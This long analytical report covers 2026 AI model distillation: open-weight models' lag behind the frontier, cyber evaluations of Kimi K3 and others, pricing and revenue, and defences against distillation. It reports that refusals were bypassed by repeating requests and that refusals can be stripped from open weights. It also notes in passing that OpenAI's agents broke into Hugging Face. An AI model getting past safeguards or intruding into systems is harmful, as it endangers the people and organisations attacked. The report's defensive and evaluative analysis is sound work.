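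All three would need the same tasks, harness and total compute, including the attempts used to collect the third copy's traces. The developer would record the cost of the borrowed traces separately. The third copy matters because any worked examples might help, whoever wrote them. The developer should also repeat each version several times and sort the tasks by how often the base model solved them before training.

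The most useful result would be the compute each copy needs to reach a given score. If the second copy eventually catches up but needs three times as much, the traces cut the compute needed for that score to a third. If it never catches up on tasks that the base model almost never solved, the traces are worth much more on those tasks. Comparing only final scores would miss this difference.

DeepSeek came fairly close in 2025, when its distilled 32-billion-parameter model clearly beat the same base model trained only with reinforcement learning. But the distilled model received no reinforcement learning after distillation, and the two models did not have equal compute.

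Among the 2026 studies, Park and colleagues come closest to making this comparison for agents. They ran reinforcement learning on the same small students with and without a teacher's help beforehand, and the help raised scores by at most two points on average. However, those students had about two billion parameters and trained on their own corrected attempts rather than recorded traces. No one has published the same comparison using recorded traces and models close to Inkling's size.

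## Kimi K3 and the length of the frontier lead

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a day after Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling. Moonshot AI released the model's weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, but trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

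In data from 1 September, Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 an ECI of 157.3 and Fable 5 162.5, with uncertainty ranges that barely overlap. Epoch re-estimates the index as results come in, so some scores here differ slightly from earlier ones. The five-point gap averages over tests on which K3's relative performance varies widely. The Decoder reports that K3 beat every other model on a test in which people compare web pages made by the models. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

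Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). None of those benchmarks covers cyber skills or long documents, and few cover hard mathematics.

### Large followers and cheap models

K3 is not cheap to run. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts its cost at $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. K3 is therefore evidence that a follower can get near the frontier with a very large model. Smaller releases are better evidence of whether frontier abilities are also moving into cheap models.

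Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison. The lag in this table runs from the day a frontier model first scored higher than the follower to the day the follower came out:

| Follower | ECI | Released | First frontier model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 31 July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.6 months |
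| Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 15 July 2026 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 9.2 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | 14 April 2026 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 11.9 months |

The smaller models are further behind. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, so a compressed version fits on a good consumer graphics card. Its lag of about a year is consistent with Epoch's August 2025 finding that models that fit on such cards match frontier performance within a year. Small changes in scores could alter the estimated lags, since GPT-5 Pro beats Inkling-Small by only 0.1 points. These developers also don't disclose enough to show how much distillation contributed to the reduction in model size.

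The leading developers also make smaller versions of their own models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 157.1 on 13 August, almost the same as K3 four weeks earlier. Customers who want last winter's frontier performance at a lower price may therefore be able to buy it from a leading developer instead of a follower.

### Was Fable 5 the teacher?

On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing from Fable 5 to build K3. According to Quartz (2026), he said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and had obtained banned Nvidia chips in Thailand.

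K3 is very unlikely to have gained most of its capabilities from Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Pre-training a model of K3's size almost certainly takes longer than that, even without fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot also says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code late in development, so a capable version must have existed some time before K3's launch.

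Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 at the end of K3's training, either by fine-tuning on its outputs or by having it grade K3's attempts. Collecting outputs can start within a day of a release, as MiniMax's did, and at the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, two weeks would yield about nine million exchanges. The US agencies' claim that K3 trained on a significant amount of Fable 5 data may therefore be true even if the data made little difference to the finished model.

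Older models are more plausible major teachers. Epoch scores GPT-5.5, released in April, at 158.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, at 157.7, both slightly above K3. If Moonshot had been distilling American models since mid-2025, as the agencies say, it didn't need Fable 5 to reach K3's level. In Interconnects, Lambert concludes from the release that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". The benchmark scores can't prove this judgement about Moonshot's engineering.

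The Decoder argues that K3's weak cyber results support the accusation. Copying could explain these results, because Fable 5 refuses some cyber requests and a weaker Claude model may answer instead, which would leave gaps in the copied traces. But K3 would also have weak results if its developer had copied nothing and put little work into cyber skills.

### How to measure a lag

Suppose *O(t)* is the best open-weight model available on date *t*, and *F(s)* the best model of any kind on an earlier date *s*. The lag on date *t* is

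$$L(t) = t - \max\{\,s \le t : F(s)\ \text{is not clearly better than}\ O(t)\,\}$$

In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI calculates this for every day in a period and takes the average. To decide what counts as clearly better, it re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates, Epoch treats it as having caught up.

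Under Epoch's rule, K3 would probably count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, whose score of 158.6 is well within K3's uncertainty range. K3's lag at launch would then be 2.8 months instead of 4.4, measured from 23 April, when OpenAI released the clearly better GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. No open-weight model in Epoch's data had passed K3 by 1 September, when the stricter count, which gives 4.4 months at launch, had reached 5.9 months.

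Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's work on the subject up to 29 October 2026. The main estimates are:

| Published by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best model, from January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, from 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
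| Epoch AI, September 2026 | The same, on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. Epoch's 2025 estimate used a different method and was 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The 2026 average would rise from four months to six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

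Chinese and open-weight models were also quite different groups until recently. At one point in 2024, the best open model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch rated level with the closed frontier. This shortened the average lag for open models but not for Chinese ones. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the two measures should now move closer together.

The choice of tests can change the measured lag for a single model. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to agent tasks and coding, scaling01 puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The same analyst gets 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score, and Epoch's later score leaves K3 between the same two American models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own tests and tends to find longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI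 evaluation* reports a lag twice Epoch's average for the same spring.

CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was less far behind in cyber skills than it was overall. Its overall performance resembled that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, while its cyber skills resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. The larger cyber gap in the October figure therefore doesn't apply to all open models.

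Epoch's October figure is the newest and covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. No general average on Epoch's list includes K3 or later models, so the four-month figure is already somewhat out of date. After K3's release, Lambert guessed that the lead was three to five months.

All of these figures look backwards, measuring how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Extending past trends, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, in March 2027. That would be a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. It is longer than the backward-looking lag partly because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date, and the estimate depends on trends that one strong release could change.

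### The parts of a follower's lag

A follower that wants to copy a new model has to wait for its release, collect traces, train on them and test the result. The leader may already have used the model internally for months. In this example, the first three dates are real and the rest are invented:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get access to Mythos Preview | 0 |
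| 7 April | Anthropic announces it for selected organisations | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class | 105 |
| 30 June | The follower finishes collecting and filtering traces | 126 |
| 25 August | The follower finishes training | 182 |
| 15 September | The follower finishes testing and releases its model | 203 |

The follower's lag is 98 days between public releases, but 203 days counting from the day Anthropic's staff had the model. Anthropic could use its model for research and programming during the 105 days before the general release, an advantage that public comparisons leave out. A fair internal comparison would count only to 25 August, when the follower has its own model, and give a lag of 182 days.

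The example is simplified. Anthropic's staff may have had an earlier version of Mythos Preview in February, and Fable 5 is a different model, perhaps a smaller one distilled from Mythos Preview, as scaling01 suspects. A release by another developer can also end the follower's wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has nearly the same ECI as Fable 5, on 23 April, so the follower could have started almost seven weeks earlier with a different teacher.

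Distillation shortens training, mainly by giving reinforcement learning a better start. It doesn't shorten testing, and it adds time spent waiting for a release and collecting traces. Suppose the follower would need eight weeks of training with the traces and 20 without them. If it starts on 9 June, it spends three weeks collecting traces and eight training, which is nine weeks less than training without them. After three weeks of testing, it finishes on 15 September. But a developer that trains on its own doesn't have to wait for Anthropic's release. If it had started on 7 April, it would have finished on the same day, with the same three weeks of testing.

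A follower with a strong base model can work quickly either way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning all training after pre-training. Z.ai announced the new model 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Traces can help with post-training, but they save much less in pre-training, and the follower still has to pre-train a new base model from time to time.

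### Can a student pass its teacher?

While the follower in the example spends 98 days copying Fable 5, the leaders keep improving their models. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, which is nearly four points in 98 days. Even a perfect copy would arrive about four points behind. Faster copying would reduce the gap, but a follower that relies only on released models can't overtake the leaders.

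Combining teachers is one way around this limit. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 90. Each averages 75. A student that keeps 90% of the better teacher's score in each subject gets 81 in both, so its average is higher than either teacher's, although it scores below the better teacher in each subject. Moonshot could combine teachers this way if it used the four American model families that the US agencies list as its teachers, but it would still have to know which teacher to use for which task.

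Reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher even within a subject, and it probably helped Inkling overtake Kimi K2.5. K3's first place on the web-page test is harder to explain by copying alone, since K3 beat the models it supposedly copied. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena runs that test, says in The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers only distil American models.

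These are leads on particular skills. In Epoch's data, every model at the overall frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. To surpass the model it distills from, a developer needs training environments, researchers and compute, and the leading developers have more compute. Followers have the advantage of already knowing what works. Lambert argues that this makes catching up cheaper than inventing the next approach, and thinks it could even produce stronger models. China could take the overall lead that way, but it would owe that lead mainly to its own research and training, with distillation providing a cheap start.

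### Dangerous abilities and lost safeguards

The same lag applies to abilities that governments would prefer to contain. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, reports tests of how well open-weight models can attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

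The cost of such attacks is also falling. At listed prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together (CAISI, 2026). The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so these results are better evidence about weakly protected companies than about well-defended ones. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, K3 never gained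 full control of the program, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

Critics of unauthorised distillation often argue, with good reason, that the student gets the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A closed model's developer can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users, but none of that is in the traces. The traces can include the teacher's refusals, but the student's developer will discard them if it keeps only successful runs. The student will then refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to.

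The safeguards were weak in all the evaluations. AISI found that they barely affected its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network.

But none of these tests shows that distillation caused the weakness. AISI and CAISI did not compare distilled models with similar models trained independently, and they don't know how much of each model's training came from a teacher. Open weights are enough to explain the weakness, because anyone who has them can remove the trained refusals and run the model without monitoring, even if the developer trained it entirely on its own data. A developer could also distill a closed model from Claude and add strong safeguards to it.

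Developers can also take more care before a release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work. The delay gives defenders more time, but people can still remove the model's refusals once the weights are public.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions. Anthropic extended this period for Mythos Preview by giving it to selected organisations two months before releasing Fable 5. If open models follow six to seven months after a closed model's release, those organisations would have eight to nine months. The estimate is uncertain because AISI's four-to-seven-month figure compares open models with closed ones from before the large jump in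 cyber skills with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

Preparation time helps only if fixes reach users. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker using this method doesn't need to find new flaws, so software makers have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, however far behind the open models are.

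Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Lambert thinks the harm would be relatively minor even if Mythos became an open-weight model today, but he expects later models to be more dangerous. He therefore wants closed models to stay several months ahead, and warns that even nine months is a very short time to prepare.

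## Prices and revenue after the open-weight releases of July 2026

A lead of several months gives a developer time to charge for abilities that no rival sells. If Kimi K3 and later releases had made such a lead worthless, the leading developers should have lost customers or cut their prices in the second half of 2026. Prices fell sharply for some cheaper models, but the cost of using the most capable models fell much less, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

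### Half the token price, nearly the same bill

When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 in July, it came close to the best American models. It was much cheaper to use than Anthropic's, but not than OpenAI's:

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.80 |
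| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, about half of OpenAI's $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the saving per task was only about 10%. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $10.57 per task on AA-Briefcase, more than Opus 4.8. AA-Briefcase tests long office tasks, such as building spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. K3 took 83 turns on average, compared with 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better work than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needed almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

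Moonshot had also raised its prices. K3's output tokens cost nearly four times as much as those of its predecessor, K2.6. Z.ai's models became more expensive to use as well. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on Artificial Analysis's index in August and cost $0.68 per task, compared with $0.84 for K3. GLM-5.3's cost was about twice the July figure for GLM-5.2, although Artificial Analysis had revised its index in between. Developers that get close to the frontier apparently don't have to keep their prices very low.

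Competition was strongest among cheaper models. On 31 July DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, with a 98% discount on cached input. Willison (2026) thought it might be the best value on the market. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% the same day, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek's model still cost about 60% less per task than Luna and scored only one point lower. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek, but Luna also had closed competitors. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had noted that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $0.26 and $0.31 per task, both slightly less than the open-weight GLM-5.2.

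Open-weight models were not always cheap to run. On a harder version of the index later in the year, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 32 at $5.01 per task and called it particularly expensive for an open-weight model of its size. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the smaller version at 28 points and $0.58 per task, about a ninth of the cost.

At the top of the market, Anthropic undercut its own Fable 5 with Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 61, one point more than Fable 5, and cost $2.03 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Opus 5 still cost about 13% more per task than Opus 4.8. Not every fall in cost was a response to K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured Fable 5 at $3.25 per task in June, so most of its fall to $2.75 probably came before anyone outside Moonshot could use K3.

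### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, contains the most detailed public accounts from a leading developer. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, whereas two quarters earlier its compute costs had exceeded its revenue.

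Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, the first quarter that includes K3 and GLM-5.3. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), after growing by almost 150% in the second quarter. The slowdown was milder in dollars, as Anthropic added $5.2 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with $6.9 billion the quarter before.

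Mowshowitz, who blogs about the AI industry, blames the slowdown mainly on users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, Fable's data retention problems and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Summer may also be a slow season. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has separated them from the effect of open-weight models. Another disruption came in June, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, leading Anthropic to suspend all customers' access until the government lifted the restrictions (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

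Profit margins are a better measure of pressure from cheap rivals than revenue, because a developer can keep its revenue growing by selling more at lower prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes employees' share awards and some other costs, was 10% in the first half of the year and 11% in the third quarter. These margins show no sign of such pressure, although falling costs could have hidden it.

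Anthropic treats distillation as a threat to its business. In Zhou's paraphrase of the filing, the company tells investors that copying could make its models less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper products. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that this harm has already happened.

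Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers competing for customers were handing out usage resets. A reset restores a subscriber's allowance early, so the subscriber gets more usage for the same listed price. Moonshot, by contrast, had to stop accepting new K3 subscribers because of demand, according to Interconnects.

### Why token counts mislead

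Open-weight models are in heavy use. Fireworks, which hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March, though the figures are from different months. Token volume is also a poor guide to revenue. If 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output, the mix Artificial Analysis uses for its average prices, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $34 billion a year at K3's list prices and less than $1 billion at those of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

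OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models through one account, is another popular source of usage figures. Several of the most used models on it are Chinese. Epoch AI calls this ranking "kinda misleading", because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. The figures leave out Claude Code subscribers and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. Programmers who use OpenRouter are also probably more willing than most to switch models to save money. But the figures can also understate the use of open models, since they leave out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

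### What four or eight months are worth

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models lose their value within months, which leaves little time to recover the cost of developing them. The amount of time depends on what customers pay after a rival catches up.

Let *m* be a model's monthly margin, its revenue minus the cost of running it, while no rival matches it. Let *n* be the monthly margin after a rival does, *L* the lead in months, and *N* the number of months the model stays on sale. Its total income is

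$$V = mL + n(N-L)$$

Suppose a model costs $3.5 billion to develop, stays on sale for a year, and earns $500 million a month while it leads. These amounts are invented, but leads of four and eight months are realistic, since Cloutier and colleagues find that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

| Monthly margin after a rival catches up | Income with a 4-month lead | Income with an 8-month lead | Shortest lead that repays $3.5 billion |
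|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 7 months |
| $150 million | $3.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 4.9 months |
| $300 million | $4.4 billion | $5.2 billion | None needed |

The last column comes from setting *V* equal to the development cost *D*, which gives

$$L = \frac{D - nN}{m - n}$$

If customers leave as soon as a cheaper model matches the developer's, cutting the lead from eight months to four turns a profit of $0.5 billion into a loss of $1.5 billion. If customers keep paying enough to preserve 60% of the developer's margin, the developer recovers the model's cost even with no lead. A developer that fears distillation may therefore gain as much from giving customers reasons to stay as from delaying the copy.

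A developer also limits the revenue it loses to copiers by releasing its own next model. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since agents became the main product. If a developer replaces its model after four months, a rival that matches the old model in the fifth month takes little revenue from the developer. But four months at $500 million a month bring in $2 billion, well short of the model's $3.5 billion cost. Such a fast schedule makes sense only if much of the research behind one model can be reused in the next, so that its cost is spread over several models.

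### Does copying discourage investment?

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that strong open models slow frontier development by reducing closed developers' margins, which leaves them less profit to reinvest, and by making investors expect lower profits and put in less money. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Lambert welcomes the result because he thinks cheaper models spread AI through the economy, let businesses build agents for their own fields, and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He expects that spread to take a long time because each business has to build its own agents.

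Whether lower prices hurt the leading developers depends on how much usage rises in response. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $6 billion left after paying for compute. A 20% price cut with no change in usage would have removed $2.3 billion, nearly 40% of that amount. To make up the loss, Anthropic would have needed about 63% more usage, assuming that compute costs rise in proportion. Such an increase would be large for a mature business but may be achievable for Anthropic, whose revenue grew by 45% in a slow quarter.

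PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44% and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. Funding has nonetheless remained available so far. PitchBook was assessing a valuation of $965 billion, and by late October Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, with the share sale likely to raise another $100 billion. Investors knew about K3 by then, but they may have been betting on growth that cheaper rivals will later prevent.

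Existing contracts would also delay any effect on investment. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity, about 70% of which the company can't cancel. If copying reduced the return on research tomorrow, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of that capacity, and would first cut back by signing fewer new contracts. Fixed commitments could also push prices down, because selling spare capacity at a thin margin is better than leaving it idle.

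Competition may also make leading developers release models sooner. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues put the equivalent delay for Fable 5 at 114 days, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. Holding a model back shortens a developer's lead over a rival that is building a similar model independently, but not over a follower that has to wait for the model's traces. The pressure to release early therefore comes more from competitors like OpenAI than from distillation.

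### What customers pay for besides the model

Traces can transfer much of a model's behaviour, but not the products around it. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues compiled, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit products such as Claude Code, but also point out that developers can train for public benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. If Fable is better at real tasks, their preference is evidence that K3 had not caught up, and weaker evidence of loyalty to Anthropic's products.

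The number of businesses that pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the filing. Much of that growth probably came before K3, so the third-quarter results are better evidence that most customers stay, at least for a few months, when a cheaper model with similar scores appears. Those results don't show that customers will stay with a worse product. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI when its own models disappointed people.

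A follower also needs enough computing capacity to serve the customers it attracts. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions shows how quickly that capacity can run out. Open weights partly solve this problem because other companies can run the model, and Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers of K3. Much of the income then goes to those providers instead of Moonshot. Anthropic's revenue fits the view that capacity is valuable, but the company was able to sell so much of it only because customers wanted Claude.

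The evidence on usage data is even weaker. A developer with millions of users can see which tasks people bring to its agents and where the agents fail, which it can't learn from purchased traces. That information could help it improve its models, but the benefit can't be measured from the revenue figures.

A leading developer's most valuable advantage may be its next model. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as using its models to build better ones, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In April, Epoch AI judged the gains from such work noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow. Leading developers can run more copies of their best models on research, including models they haven't released, so a follower with perfect traces of last month's model would still lack this advantage. On a later version of the Intelligence Index,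 reported by The Code, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, while K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 44. Fable 5, the leader when K3 came out, scored 50. The newer models had therefore widened the lead over K3 from six points to nine, and some of the customers who stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI may have been paying for that improvement.

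## What developers and governments do to stop unauthorised distillation

Customers who buy an agent's work also get some of its value as training data, because their harness has to receive the agent's actions and a student model can learn good habits from them. A developer could run the whole agent on its own machines and return only the finished work, but customers then couldn't check commands before they run. Developers therefore concentrate on hiding the agent's reasoning and keeping copiers from getting accounts. Most of these measures also have drawbacks for honest customers.

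### Terms of use and the law

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, while many open-weight licences allow it. Sequoia Capital points out that Thinking Machines Lab could lawfully start Inkling's fine-tuning with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but could not have used GPT or Claude this way. If Moonshot distilled American models, as the US agencies allege, some of those models' abilities may have reached an American developer through China. Sequoia wants American developers to sell training rights, but only to verified companies. The rights might cover only models that are some way behind the frontier and lack the most sensitive biological and cyber skills.

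The ban doesn't affect most customers, since few of them build models. It matters more to start-ups and researchers who want a cheap model for their own field and can't be sure what counts as competing.

Terms of use are contracts, so a developer can close an account and sue its holder for breach. These remedies are little use against a company that bought access through a reseller under a false name. Copyright is weak protection too, because US law requires a human author, and text that a model writes by itself has none. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published by Just Security, describes whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets as a novel question. Hidden reasoning seems a better candidate than answers that anyone with an account can buy. According to the article, charges of unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the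 campaigns used fraudulent credentials, but American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

### Checking accounts and blocking requests

In February Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had exploited most. Students, researchers and small companies therefore face extra checks. Banning accounts has limited effect if new ones replace them within hours, as Just Security describes. By October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data, according to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

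The requests in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. In some, the sender asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show the reasoning behind every conclusion, as any business might. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts are coordinated, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

It also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That is a low rate for a chatbot but less so for an agent, which calls the model many times per task. If the rate applies to each request and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest run of 50 calls meets at least one wrongful block is at most

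$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The errors probably affect mostly a few customers whose work resembles extraction. Those customers are also charged for them, because since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep triggering those safeguards.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who wanted to buy trillions of tokens. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together was 150 to 400 billion tokens. But even ten trillion tokens at $10 per million would bring in $100 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A smaller developer with spare capacity might find such customers harder to refuse.

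### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has tested how much access to Claude's hidden reasoning helps developers who try to copy the model. 许 reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. This supports the suspicion that Claude was a poor teacher in the terminal experiments partly because its reasoning was hidden. But 71.8% is close to the 73.5% that MAI-Thinking-1 reached without a teacher, so developers with only the summaries can still build a capable agent.

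Claude's interface returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its reasoning. To protect these blocks, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block, and returns an error if they differ. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August.

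Harness builders have good reasons to edit an agent's history, such as to add a reminder, change the available tools, or replace old steps with a summary so that the model has less to reread (compaction). Under the new rule, they must either rewrite that part of their software or let the interface drop the reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can greatly increase output tokens, which raises the cost per task. Anthropic offers its own compaction and tool-changing functions instead, but its own products, such as Claude Code, need no changes, so the defence puts competing harnesses at a small disadvantage. However, an unchanged history is easier to cache, so some customers will pay less.

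On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use that block. This restriction also protects private information if someone leaks a transcript, but a customer who switches accounts during a task may get slower and more expensive answers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure covers reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting Claude's actions and final answers. The estimate also excludes any extraction that Anthropic fails to notice.

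### Altering or marking the answers

A developer can also make the answers themselves less useful for training. Suppose the teacher would normally choose token *v* with probability *p(v)*, and the developer has an estimate *h(v)* of how much that token would harm a student trained on it. The model could then choose tokens with probability

$$q(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda h(v)}$$

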